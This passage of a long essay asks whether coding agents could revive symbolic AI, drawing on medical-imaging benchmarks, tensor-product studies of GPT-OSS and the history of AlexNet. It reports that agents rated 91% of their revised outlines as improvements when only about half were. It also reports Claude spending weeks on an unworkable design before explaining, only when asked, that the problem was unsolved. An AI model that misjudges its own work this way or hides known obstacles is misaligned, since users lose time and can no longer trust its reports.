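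Weng shares the doubt, writing, "I cannot imagine an agent writing pure Python code" that solves ImageNet without a neural network. ImageNet is a collection of more than a million labeled photographs. For robots, Weng proposes using small neural networks to perceive objects, and rules to handle safety, recovery and new experience. Such a robot would need a neural network whenever it ran, so its rules would count as a component and not as a product.

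Agents have now written enough vision programs to test the objection. The programs do well on very simple images, though not mainly because of the rules. Poesia and Sampaio applied their method to small pictures of handwritten digits and got 96.9% right, compared with 98.8% for the better of two neural networks. One of the written functions counted loose ends of ink, which a 5 has and an 8 doesn't. But decision trees working directly on the pixels got 95.6%. On small pictures of clothing, the written functions added only 0.2 percentage points.

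Medical scans are a harder test. In *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write programs that outline organs, tumors and other structures. The researchers scored each outline from 0 to 1 by its overlap with an expert's. In one condition, the agents could use only classical methods, not neural networks.

| Average overlap score | Nine tasks with flat images | Four tasks with 3D scans |
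|---|---|---|
| Agents' best classical programs | 0.494 | 0.685 |
| Agents' best small neural networks | 0.602 | 0.664 |
| nnU-Net, a standard neural system | 0.605 | 0.779 |

The classical programs did much better than you would expect from the palm-tree objection, reaching 82% of nnU-Net's score on flat images and 88% on 3D scans. They beat nnU-Net on ultrasound images of fetal hearts, by 0.749 to 0.719, but were far behind on masses inside the heart, at 0.483 to 0.804. On flat images, letting the agents train neural networks improved the result in all 22 matched comparisons. On 3D scans, the agents' networks did worse than the classical programs, probably because the agents had only eight hours on an ordinary processor to train them.

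Scans are also easier to analyze than photographs in that their content is more predictable. Hospitals take them from standard angles, and the program is told which structure to find, while a palm tree in a photograph may appear at any size, in any light, and partly hidden by other objects.

The same agents improved their outlines greatly when Cao and colleagues gave them the true overlap score after each attempt. Programs that were mostly classical then outperformed nnU-Net on average. A hospital can't supply that score for a new patient, because computing it requires the correct outline. Without it, the agents looked at their revised outlines and rated 91% of them as improvements, when only about half were. Agents improve rules quickly in games because the score shows when a change has worked, but in much of perception they have no such score.

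*Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) reports a related failure. Language models wrote the weights of small image classifiers instead of training them. The classifiers correctly labeled between 19% and 30% of pictures of ten kinds of object, where guessing gives 10%. The paper's explanation is that a language model can state what a word means but not what a number at a particular pixel should be. In one version, the language model saw 1,920 labeled pictures and its classifier reached 29.7%, while ordinary training reached 31.7% with only 100 labels. So training may beat explicit knowledge on images even when data are scarce.

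Garnier and colleagues saw something similar with fluids. Their agent wrote a worse program when they gave it measurements from the entire flow around a cylinder instead of from a few sensors. Rules can still work with rich input, though. Their successful program for the turbulent channel used full maps of the flow along both walls and applied one simple rule at every point.

### Two sentences that disagree

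Written language causes similar trouble, even though it already consists of symbols. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are terrible at designing AI systems*, describes a user who asked an AI agent, Claude, to build a tool that would flag contradictions among stored notes. Claude set out to translate every note into logical statements and compare them with a solver. After spending weeks on it, the user asked why it didn't work, and Claude explained that the problem was 130 years old and had no known solution.

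As with the ban on vehicles in a park, the difficulty was deciding which formulas to write. "Anna can't stand fish" and "Anna had the salmon again" may or may not conflict, depending on whether she chose the meal, which the reader can't tell from the wording. Goedecke points out that a language model can do the job fairly easily by reading the notes and looking for contradictions. For this task, using the neural network directly worked better than any rules it could write.

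Goedecke has also seen agents sort flashcards by keyword when another call to a language model would have been better. This may be because most of the code in their training data predates language models, or because agents are still poor at software design. These are one developer's observations, but if agents choose rules partly for either of these reasons, a growing number of agent-written rule systems won't prove that rules have become competitive.

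### Fifty thousand lines

Agent-written rules might be worth having even if they were slightly worse than a neural network, if people could understand them. For this reason, the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse has proposed using opaque language models to write interpretable AI systems. People would then rely on a program they could inspect rather than on the model that wrote it.

One argument for Skalse's approach is that it is no harder than interpreting a neural network. Interpretability researchers try to explain how an existing network works, while Skalse's approach needs a program that does the same job about as well, together with an explanation of that program. A network that researchers had managed to explain would meet this requirement. Skalse's approach may be much easier, though, because the agent is free to choose a program that people find clear.

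The argument doesn't show that either problem has a solution. A strong chess program may have to value some odd-looking feature of a position just because positions with that feature tend to win. A reader who kept asking why would eventually find no reason except that it works on average. Skalse accepts this but doesn't think it is fatal, because people often give each other such advice, for instance to start a maze from the end, and understand it without a deeper justification. Skalse also expects that competitive systems would need to keep some parts that nobody can interpret.

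A supporter of the idea suggested having language models write a thousand functions that detect features of chess positions. Poesia and Sampaio's chess system, which used up to a thousand functions, is close to that experiment. One version had 50,000 lines of code. At 200 lines an hour, a person would need more than six working weeks to read it once. Each function is clear and has an English description. But the system combines them with 500 decision trees, each up to 50 tests deep, so a single judgment can involve up to 25,000 tests. A reader could therefore understand every line and still not know why the program prefers one position to another.

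Large programs have some advantages over weights. Poesia and Sampaio trained a similar system to tell land birds from water birds, and it often misclassified land birds that appeared in front of water. They used a standard feature-ranking method to find the functions that contributed most to one such mistake, and the descriptions of two of them mentioned vegetation. The program had been relying on the background instead of the bird. Finding the same fault in a neural network is possible but takes more work, because its internal features have no descriptions.

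Size is also a poor measure of readability. Weng points out that a well-organized program of 500 lines can be easier to maintain than one of 80 lines in which everything affects everything else. Agents can be told to simplify, as Weng's were, and the fluid programs show that a good result can be very short, though those problems may have had short solutions. A comment on *Constructability*, a related proposal for AI made of plainly written code, reports a small image test in which the modular system got 79% right and ordinary deep learning got 92%. The modules in that test were themselves small neural networks.

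If people can state exactly what they want from a program, they may not need to read it. Nobody has to understand a LeanPlan heuristic to trust that it never overestimates, because Lean has checked the proof. But Skalse's proposal is meant for general AI systems, where the property people care about is closer to "does nothing harmful", which nobody knows how to write as a theorem.

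## The view that neural networks already contain symbols

Language models do arithmetic, follow grammar and write programs, so something inside them must keep track of which number or word goes where. Some researchers conclude that trained networks have learned symbols. If so, symbolic AI may not need a revival. This would also support the "necessary" half of Newell and Simon's hypothesis, that anything with general intelligence will turn out to be a symbol system.

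### John loves the girl

The argument that networks need symbols long predates the evidence that they have them. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", a property they called systematicity. Someone who learns a language from a phrase book may lack it, because they can memorize how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn were prepared to bet that most animals are systematic too, so that an animal that can learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle can also learn to pick the one where the triangle is larger.

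They explained this by saying that the two thoughts about John, like the two sentences, have the same parts in a different arrangement. In the networks they criticized, a unit standing for "John as lover" was no more connected to one for "John as loved" than to one for "has a handle". Such a network might learn both thoughts, but its design would also allow it to learn only one.

McLaughlin's *Systematicity redux* sets out the resulting dilemma. Networks that can't explain systematicity are an inadequate theory of the mind, and networks that explain it by implementing a symbol system are no alternative to the symbolic theory. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to networks that merely implement symbols. They noted that a VAX computer, which runs symbolic programs, is also a network of units that pass on signals and switch at a threshold.

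The second possibility would disappoint a psychologist hoping for a new theory of the mind, but it would suit an engineer well, because a network that learned a symbol system from data would have avoided the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

Chater and Oaksford objected in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (1990) that Fodor and Pylyshyn had assumed neural networks have no structured representations, when many researchers were trying to add such representations to them.

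### Adding up a sentence

One such attempt was the tensor product representation. *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems* (Smolensky, 1987) introduced it, and a longer paper, *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), developed it. It addresses the difficulty of recording who does what to whom in a network, which represents everything as vectors, or lists of numbers. If John is (2, 1) and the girl is (1, 3), adding them gives (3, 4) whether John loves the girl or she loves him.

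Smolensky's method also gives a vector to each role, meaning a position in the structure. For example, the lover role could be (1, 1) and the loved-one role (1, −1). Whatever occupies a role is its filler. To bind a filler to a role, you multiply each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector. You then add the results for the two roles together.

| | John loves the girl | The girl loves John |
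|---|---|---|
| Lover | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 3, 3 |
| Loved one | 1, −1, 3, −3 | 2, −2, 1, −1 |
| Sum | 3, 1, 4, −2 | 3, −1, 4, 2 |

The sums now differ, and simple arithmetic recovers the parts. To find the lover in the first sentence, take half of 3 + 1 and half of 4 − 2. That gives (2, 1), which is John. Subtracting within each pair instead of adding gives (1, 3), the girl. In general the representation is

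Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

where fᵢ is a filler, rᵢ is its role and ⊗ is the multiplication in the table. Recovery is exact as long as no role's vector is a combination of the others. A third role, for the verb, would therefore need a longer vector.

John has the same vector in both sentences, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for. But none of the four numbers in the sum stands for John, so a person looking at them would see no symbols.

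### Replacing the network's numbers

Smolensky proposed this as a way to design networks. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, 2026) tested whether ordinary networks develop it on their own.

They started with small networks that reverse lists of letters. One half of such a network, the encoder, turns the list into a vector, and the other half, the decoder, turns the vector into the reversed list. The researchers fitted an equation to the encoder's vectors:

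W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The fillers are the letters, the roles are their positions, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result. The researchers then replaced the encoder with the equation and checked whether the decoder still produced the right list. When the roles counted positions from both ends, the decoder was right at least 99.98% of the time in all ten networks. It did badly when they counted only from the left, although that is also a sensible way to describe a list. The equation is therefore too rigid to match an encoder with just any choice of roles, so its successes are informative.

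The main test used GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI language model with public weights, in four domains: arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. The tasks included calculating sums such as 7 + −6 × 3, choosing a conclusion that followed from two premises, predicting the output of a short Python program, and putting a sentence into the passive. At every layer, McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's vectors for the problem with vectors from their equation. On all six tasks, accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the unmodified model's.

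They also edited parts of the model's own vectors. In −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the equation's vector for a 3 in that position and added its vector for an 8 there. The model should then answer −34 instead of −14, and edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. Other edits moved a word to a new role. After one such edit, the model answered as if "the economists stopped the polite tourists" had called the economists polite.

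| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Swap two numbers in a calculation | 97.8% |
| Move a letter to another list in a program | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective to another noun | 98.0% |
| Move a relative clause to another noun | 95.8% |
| Move a prepositional phrase to another noun | 89.2% |
| Average of all 31 kinds of edit | 90.3% |

Another experiment bears directly on Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint about "John as lover". An equation could succeed by having a separate vector for every pairing of word and role. McCoy and colleagues therefore withheld some pairings while fitting the equation, such as a particular noun as the subject, and tested it on those. If the model stored each pairing separately, the equation could place the unfamiliar words correctly only by chance, which for three words is one time in six. It did much better than chance on five of the six tasks. The exception was arithmetic,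 where the evidence for reusable parts is therefore weaker.

### Where the structure comes from

Nobody designed GPT-OSS to use tensor products. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) suggest that networks acquire such abilities from data that symbolic systems produced, including ordinary language, mathematics and computer code. Some developers also use symbolic checkers to train models to reason.

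Griffiths and colleagues draw a different lesson from these abilities than Fodor and Pylyshyn would. About 67% of the sentences that GPT-2, an early language model, wrote had a grammatical structure found in no sentence of its training data. If a network can do that, the same ability in people no longer shows that their minds manipulate symbols. Griffiths and colleagues make a comparison to bird flight, where aerodynamics explains why wings produce lift, while feathers and muscles explain how a bird uses its wings. Logic and grammar may likewise describe the problem a mind or network solves without describing how it solves it.

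The claim about data covers both symbolic engines, such as compilers and proof checkers, and people, who produce English. Whether people are symbol systems was the original question. Griffiths and colleagues also leave open whether networks need this much symbolic data. Networks trained on roughly what a child sees and hears do not yet have strong symbolic abilities, but they were also trained on far less data overall.

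*Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* (Lampinen, 2026) treats symbols mainly as tools outside the mind. People learn algebra with effort, by writing equations down and working in small steps. In time they can do some of it in their heads, though imperfectly. In one of Lampinen's early experiments, people worked through examples from group theory and then scored close to chance on questions about the general rules. Professional mathematicians also publish mistakes. Both facts would be surprising if people reasoned by formal logic.

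Lampinen thinks language models do mathematics in the same way. In 2026 one of them disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for almost 90 years, with a counterexample short enough to fit in a tweet. The mathematician Terence Tao called its construction "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". The model probably wrote equations and may have used symbolic software, as a mathematician would, but Lampinen argues that the intelligence lay in seeing which path to follow. The full details of how the model found the counterexample are not public, but the example counts against the hope that plain symbolic search would have been enough.

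This conflicts with McCoy and colleagues less than it seems to. They studied problems that a short program can solve perfectly, while Lampinen is concerned with discoveries for which nobody has such a program. Lampinen also agrees with them that networks only approximate symbol systems.

### What the equation leaves out

A close approximation of a network's vectors doesn't by itself show that the network computes with symbols. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a finished feather without explaining how it grew. They don't claim that GPT-OSS multiplies fillers by roles.

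The researchers also supplied part of the structure by writing a program for each task that assigned the roles. In 7 + −6 × 3, this program identified the numbers to be multiplied. The equation then added one contribution for each number or sign. It never multiplied −6 by 3, so the rest of the network must have done that while producing the answer. The experiment therefore replaced the model's representation of the problem but left most of the solving to the model.

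Fodor and Pylyshyn's own standard is easier to meet. They held that a symbolic machine needs explicit data structures, but its rules can be built in without being written out. GPT-OSS appears to have such structures, and the edits show that its later processing depends on the position of each part. This is good evidence that it uses something like symbols on these six tasks.

McCoy and colleagues favor what Smolensky calls limitivism, the view that networks come close to being symbol systems without quite becoming them. They cite the 90.3% average for the edits, but flaws in the editing method could also explain the failures. A more convincing result comes from a second network, which they trained to reconstruct a sentence from the vector that a language model assigns to the period at its end. It reconstructed 71% of complex sentences exactly from the vectors in GPT-OSS's middle layer, and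 96% from the equation's versions of those vectors, although it had never trained on the equation's versions. The symbolic pattern must therefore have been present in the real vectors, mixed with something that obscured it.

The part that such equations leave unexplained may be large. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) fitted the same kind of equation to simple sentences. It explained over 90% of the variation in the vectors from embedding models, which are built to summarize text as vectors. For ordinary language models, they report only that it explained over 60%. The unexplained variation could be noise, or it could reflect the vaguer knowledge of meaning and context that rules have failed to capture.

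Networks also still show the gaps that Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted. In a 2020 experiment by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may build well-structured representations only for combinations that appeared in its training data. A hand-written grammar would not have this problem, because it applies the same rule to every noun.

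Still, the findings are some evidence against Sun's Compression Principle, under which richer models should need fewer symbols. GPT-OSS is a very rich model compared with expert systems, yet it seems to have developed symbols without being designed to.

### Getting the symbols out

Symbols inside a network don't make symbolic AI viable in any of the three senses. The strong sense rules out trained networks, the component sense requires an engine that someone can disconnect, and the product sense requires a product that runs by itself. If researchers extracted the symbols and turned them into a working program, it could be viable only in the product sense, because its contents would come from a network.

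The 2026 study falls far short of this because it edited a problem the model was reading, not anything the model had learned. In the garage example, the same technique might make a network treat a seven-year-old battery as a four-year-old one. It would not find the rule that batteries over five years old need replacing, or change the threshold to eight years for every future car. The rule is in the weights, and the equation describes only the vectors that the weights produce.

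An extracted system would need a way to discover roles without a person naming them, which Paul Soulos and colleagues achieved in 2020 with a much smaller network. It would also need the operations that turn one structure into another. Extraction wouldn't be useful for the six tasks in the study, because a programmer could write a perfect program for them. It would be valuable for tasks where hand-written rules fail, such as spotting contradictions between people's notes, but the unexplained part of the vectors is also most likely to matter in those tasks. If that part is noise, the extracted program could outperform the network, as the cleaned-up vectors did, but if it holds knowledge, the program will be worse than the network.

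A fair test would start with a task that networks do well and no known program does. Researchers would extract a program from the network, switch off the network, and run both on new cases, including familiar words in unfamiliar positions. The program should come close to the network's accuracy, and a person should be able to change one of its rules and correctly predict what else will change. It should also beat a program that a coding agent wrote for the same task at the same cost, since otherwise there would be little reason to extract one from the weights. The researchers would have to report how much of the structure they supplied themselves, because having to write a new parser for every subject would bring back the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

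## How neural networks became viable in 2012

None of these routes has brought symbolic AI back yet, but most AI researchers had also given up on neural networks, twice, before neural networks took over the field. MIT Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence* raises the question of why such an important technique had to "lie in wait for so long". People who hope for a symbolic revival often cite this history. It supports their case only if symbolic AI also lacks something it could still gain, so it matters what neural networks had lacked.

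### From one layer to many

In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt said the perceptron would be the first device to think like the human brain, in a New York Times article that IEEE Spectrum quotes. The perceptron had only one layer of adjustable weights, and in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such a machine can't compute some very simple functions.

A one-layer network cannot, for example, control a stairway light that is on when exactly one of its two switches is up. The network adds a weight for each raised switch and turns on the light if the total exceeds a threshold. Each weight has to exceed the threshold by itself, because the light is on when only one switch is up. The threshold can't be below zero, because the light is off when both switches are down. The two weights together therefore also exceed the threshold, so the network wrongly leaves the light on when both switches are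 up.

A second layer of weights solves this problem, but nobody had a good way to train one, and by the early 1970s AI researchers had largely rejected neural networks, according to Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*. Backpropagation solved the training problem by working backward from the error at the output to calculate how much each weight in each layer contributed to it.

Geoffrey Hinton, who became the best-known advocate of neural networks, tells the story of backpropagation in a lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*. Several people invented the method independently, including Paul Werbos in 1974. Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams reinvented it in 1981, tried it on one problem, and abandoned it because it didn't work very well. Hinton returned to it in 1985, and the three published a convincing example in 1986.

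Yann LeCun used backpropagation to train convolutional networks, which apply the same small detectors at every position in a picture. The 1989 version had fewer than 10,000 weights and learned to read digits from 7,291 small images. LeCun's system at one point read more than 10% of all checks deposited in the United States, according to a Cade Metz book quoted in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

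These networks failed on larger and more complex pictures, and in the 1990s most machine learning researchers moved to support vector machines. These learn just one layer of weights, on top of features that training doesn't change. They took less expertise to use, gave repeatable results and had a better theory behind them. In 1995 two researchers made bets about neural networks that they both lost. Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of support vector machines, bet that nobody would be using large networks trained with backpropagation by 2005, and Larry Jackel of Bell Labs bet that people would have a theory of why such networks worked by 2000.

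### Corrections that faded away

Sepp Hochreiter, a student in Munich, worked out in 1991 why networks with many layers learned so badly. Backpropagation passes a correction backward from the output, multiplying it at each layer by a weight and by the slope of the neuron's response. Neurons at the time used an S-shaped response, and in one common version its slope is never more than ¼. If the weights are around 1, the correction shrinks at least fourfold per layer, and after ten layers less than a millionth of it is left. The early layers therefore barely change, which is known as the vanishing-gradient problem.

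In 2006, Geoffrey Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh found a way to train deep networks, called layer-wise pretraining. They trained the first layer by itself to capture patterns in unlabeled data, then trained the second layer on the output of the first, and so on. Backpropagation then only had to fine-tune the weights.

Faster chips arrived at about the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do many simple calculations at once, which both video games and neural networks need. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng reported training networks up to 70 times faster on GPUs. That year Hinton's group used GPUs to train a speech recognizer, and the quality of the results surprised even Hinton. In 2011 Microsoft's deep network made a third fewer errors than the standard method on telephone conversations.

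The next advances were in image recognition. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland set a record for recognizing handwritten digits, using plain backpropagation on a GPU without pretraining. Their convolutional network DanNet won four image contests in 2011. In one, it misread just over 0.5% of German traffic signs, compared with about 1.2% for people. Hsu writes that the small size of the datasets kept these results from changing the field.

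### AlexNet

Fei-Fei Li's group released ImageNet, the dataset that changed the field, in 2009. Its annual contest, which started in 2010, gave every team the same 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each test picture, and its "top-5 error" was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton built AlexNet, the 2012 winner. It was a convolutional network with eight layers, 650,000 artificial neurons and 60 million weights. A network LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 weights. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards in a bedroom at his parents' house. Each training run took five to six days and went through the pictures about 90 times.

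*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of their 2012 paper with new commentary, reports a top-5 error of 15.3% in the 2012 ImageNet contest, against 26.2% for the runner-up. That result came from averaging seven networks, two of which had first trained on ImageNet's full collection of 15 million pictures. Averaging five networks trained only on the contest's pictures gave 16.4%. A single network got 18.2%, which would still have won by eight percentage points.

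| Year | Winner | Neural network? | Top-5 error | Fall since the previous winner listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | No | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | XRCE | No | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | Yes | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Yes | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | Yes | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | Yes | 3.57% | 47% |
| 2017 | SENet | Yes | 2.25% | 37% in two years |

The figures up to 2014 come from the organizers' history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), and use only the contest's data. Later figures come from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which gives a trained person's error as about 5%.

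### Did the trend break?

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* makes the jump look fairly modest. The best error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011, then by another 9.4 in 2012. That was almost four years of progress in one year, which put AlexNet about three years ahead of the trend. But cutting an error rate from 2% to 1% is harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%, and on two scales that account for this, AlexNet was four or six years ahead. For comparison, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at the previous rate.

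All of these estimates for AlexNet are fragile because they depend on a single earlier change in the error, from 2010 to 2011. They also measure only the 2012 jump, and the later winners matter more. If the error had kept falling by 9% a year, it would not have reached ResNet's 2015 level until about 2033.

Part of that acceleration came from more people taking part. Teams entered the contest 21 times in its first three years combined, then 24 teams entered in 2013 and 36 in 2014. AlexNet's result was also easy to reproduce. In 2013, most entries used convolutional networks, and at least nine teams beat AlexNet's 16.4% error rate.

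The contest also made the change look more sudden than it was. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), nobody entered a deep learning model in 2010 or 2011, and AlexNet was the only one in 2012. The winning method therefore changed in 2012, and the earlier winning scores showed none of deep learning's progress. Anyone following neural networks on digit, speech and traffic sign recognition would have seen them improving for several years before that.

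### What had changed since 1986

The main idea was old. AlexNet was a larger version of LeCun's networks and learned by backpropagation. Data and chips were not enough without a method that could use them. Every team in 2012 had the same 1.2 million pictures, and AlexNet's rivals had access to similar chips. A year earlier, the University of Amsterdam had trained a support vector machine on a GPU for one of the contest's other tasks.

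A short calculation shows how much computation AlexNet used:

1. Its layers need about 720 million multiplications to process one picture, and an addition goes with each.
2. Training takes about three times as much work as processing, because backpropagation has to go back through the layers. That makes about 4.3 billion operations per picture.
3. Ninety passes through 1.2 million pictures bring the total to about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations.
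4. Over five and a half days, that is about a trillion operations a second.

LeCun's 1989 network trained for three days on a Sun workstation, which by the same arithmetic performed about 250,000 operations a second. A research computer of 1986 probably managed closer to 100,000. The two gaming cards were therefore about ten million times as fast as the 1986 computer, which would have needed roughly 150,000 years to train AlexNet. Even a Cray-2, the fastest supercomputer of the time, would have needed almost eight years at its theoretical top speed.

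This may explain why Hinton has given two very different figures for how much too slow computers were. In the lecture, he said they had been "thousands of times too slow", while teaching slides from the University of Waterloo credit him with saying millions. Thousands is about right for a supercomputer at realistic speeds, and millions for the machines that most researchers had.

The labeled pictures also depended on a new service, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Li's group first planned to hire Princeton undergraduates to sort the pictures, but calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Mechanical Turk cut the time to two years. Krizhevsky and colleagues call this dataset "the essential missing ingredient".

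Several other decisive changes took only a line or two of code. AlexNet's neurons output max(0, x) instead of an S-shaped function of x. These *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs, have a slope of 1 whenever x is positive, so they don't shrink the correction. In a test on small pictures, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached a given level of accuracy six times as fast as one with S-shaped neurons. If the same ratio held for AlexNet, S-shaped neurons would have lengthened each training run from less than a week to about a month. Choosing a better spread for the random starting weights takes another line. ResNet's main improvement, in 2015, was to add each block's input to its output, which made networks of more than a hundred layers trainable.

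The small fixes that improved neural networks needed larger machines, so they don't show that symbolic AI is also one line of code away from working. An engineer who rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network in 2022 found that ReLUs alone hardly improved it. A set of modern techniques, including some that slowed training, cut its mistakes from 82 to 32 on 2,007 test digits. Seven times as much data, without the new techniques, cut them to 54, and the techniques and extra data together cut them to 24. Someone with today's knowledge could therefore have built a much better digit reader in 1989, but could not have built AlexNet.

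Researchers also knew where to look for fixes, because Hochreiter had identified what was going wrong. The corresponding diagnosis for symbolic AI, the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, doesn't identify any particular line of code to change. Any failed method might be missing only a small fix, so that possibility alone is little evidence that symbolic AI could become viable again.

### Who saw it coming

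Nobody seems to have predicted the whole combination. Li believed in large datasets but gave little thought to neural networks, which she later said had seemed like "a dusty artifact". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, promoted CUDA, the software that let scientists program GPUs, for weather simulation and oil exploration. Sutskever came closest. He believed that networks would keep improving with more data, and in 2011 he persuaded Krizhevsky to try ImageNet.

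Hinton was right about the outcome but expected a different route to it. In the abstract of a talk, *How to learn an object recognition system with millions of parameters*, Hinton argued that a vision system would need about as many parameters as the brain's has synapses, around a trillion, and would therefore have to learn its features from unlabeled pictures. AlexNet won with 60 million parameters, and none of its training used unlabeled pictures. (Unlabeled data became crucial later, for language models.)

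Hinton's persistence isn't much help in forecasting either, because Lenat was just as persistent with Cyc. Unlike Cyc, neural networks had produced measurable improvements on public tests.

In 2009 an outsider had many reasons to doubt neural networks. Textbooks treated them as a backwater. Downloads of CUDA peaked that year and then fell for three years, and Nvidia refused Hinton's request for a free graphics card. The main computer vision conference gave ImageNet a poster instead of a talk. A reader of Understanding AI's article argued that the conventional wisdom had been correct, since the parts didn't work until someone combined them. That describes 2009 fairly, but skeptics had also assumed that neural networks would never work on natural photographs, and the evidence was against that assumption.

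The encouraging signs were also public. Neural networks had been reading checks for more than a decade. Pretraining had made deeper networks trainable, GPUs had made training much faster, and the speech results were good. Computation had been getting cheaper for decades, and Li had just released millions of labeled pictures. The most useful evidence would have come from training the same network on more and more data and plotting how many mistakes it made, as the engineer did much later with LeCun's digits.

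From all this, an outsider could reasonably have expected neural networks to succeed at vision within the next ten or fifteen years, but had no reason to expect it in 2012 in particular. The gaming cards of 2009 were slower and had less memory than Krizhevsky's, but several together could probably have trained a similar network in a few weeks. If Sutskever and Krizhevsky had started earlier, the breakthrough might have come in 2010, and without them it might have come a few years after 2012.

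### What symbolic AI could be waiting for

Neural networks had lacked enough computation and labeled data. Both became much cheaper for reasons that had little to do with neural networks, and the networks improved as they got more of each. Anyone making a similar case for symbolic AI has to identify an input that would also become much cheaper and would improve symbolic systems as they got more of it.

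More computing power alone isn't enough to make symbolic AI viable again. Symbolic programs have had access to the same faster machines as neural networks since 1986, and SAT solvers soon stop benefiting from more processor time. Better search algorithms have helped at least as much as better hardware, but mainly on problems that people had already formalized.

Collections of formal proofs look more like ImageNet. They used to grow slowly because people wrote them by hand, but AI agents now add to them very quickly, as the projects on Fermat's Last Theorem and finite simple groups show. A prover can use every theorem in such a collection as a lemma. But a larger collection also gives a symbolic prover more options to search at each step, so adding proofs doesn't automatically improve its performance. Neural provers benefit more directly because they can learn from the proofs which steps tend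 to work. Even a much larger collection will contain very little about everyday things such as batteries or headlights.

The best candidate for making symbolic AI viable again is cheap programming labor. ImageNet also depended on cheap labor. Li's group paid three people to look at each of 14 million pictures, which produced about 42 million judgments in two years. Cyc took forty years to accumulate 30 million rules, because writing a rule took training and each one had to work alongside the existing rules. Almost anyone can say whether a photograph shows a zebra, and no label has to be consistent with the others. Coding agents could make rules like Cyc's nearly as cheap as labels, and they can test how a new rule interacts with the old ones.

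We still lack evidence that rule systems keep improving as agents write more rules. The decision trees that used a language model's chess features soon stopped gaining from more data, while the neural network kept improving. XCON became harder to change as it grew. A good test would keep the coding agent the same, give it ten and then a hundred times the budget, and measure the resulting programs' errors on new cases in a field such as garage repair or document reading. If errors fell steadily with each increase, symbolic AI would have the kind of evidence that neural networks had before 2012.

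Even then, the evidence would only support symbolic AI as something neural networks produce, because coding agents are neural networks. A purely symbolic system would need some other way to turn computation into knowledge. Krizhevsky and colleagues limited their claim to tasks that combine "many different, noisy cues", which does not rule out symbolic AI in areas such as chip design. But general AI systems have to handle noisy cues constantly.

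Neural networks also competed with an approach that had stopped improving. The best ImageNet entry without a neural network had an error rate of 25.8% in 2011 and 26.2% in 2012, the year AlexNet arrived. Symbolic AI would have to beat neural systems that are still improving rapidly, and every advance that makes coding agents better at writing rules also improves those systems.

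## Which other stalled methods revived and which did not

People cite neural networks as a precedent because neural networks came back. Hardly anyone writes about methods that stalled in 1990 and are still stalled, so the examples people remember are mostly revivals. Suppose 100 methods stall and 10 eventually recover. If historians write about 8 of those 10 and 8 of the other 90, a reader will see 16 cases, half of them revivals, and estimate the chance of revival at 50% instead of 10%.

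The list below deliberately includes failures. Some of the dates are rough, because methods rarely stall on a particular day.

| Method | First demonstrated | Stall | Outcome | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | 8 years | Revived | New money and a heavier cable |
| Neural networks | 1958 | About 15 years, then about 17 | Revived | More data and faster chips |
| SAT solving | 1962 | About 34 years | Revived | Clause learning |
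| Random games in computer Go | 1993 | 13 years | Revived | Combination with tree search |
| Genetic programming | 1985 | Nearly 20 years | Revived as a component | Language models that propose the changes |
| Lisp machines | 1970s | Since about 1987 | Not revived | Cheap standard chips |
| Fifth Generation machines | 1980s | Since 1992 | Not revived | Cheap standard chips |
| Semantic Web | About 2001 | Since about 2010 | Not revived | Too little reward for labeling pages |
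| Supersonic airliners | 1969 | Since 2003 | Not revived | Fuel costs and noise |

Genetic programming evolves a population of programs, as AlexNot does, by altering them or swapping pieces between them. John Koza popularized the method in the 1990s, but random changes usually break a program, and the method came to be used mainly in niches such as antenna design. In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch used a language model to propose the changes and found new results in combinatorics.

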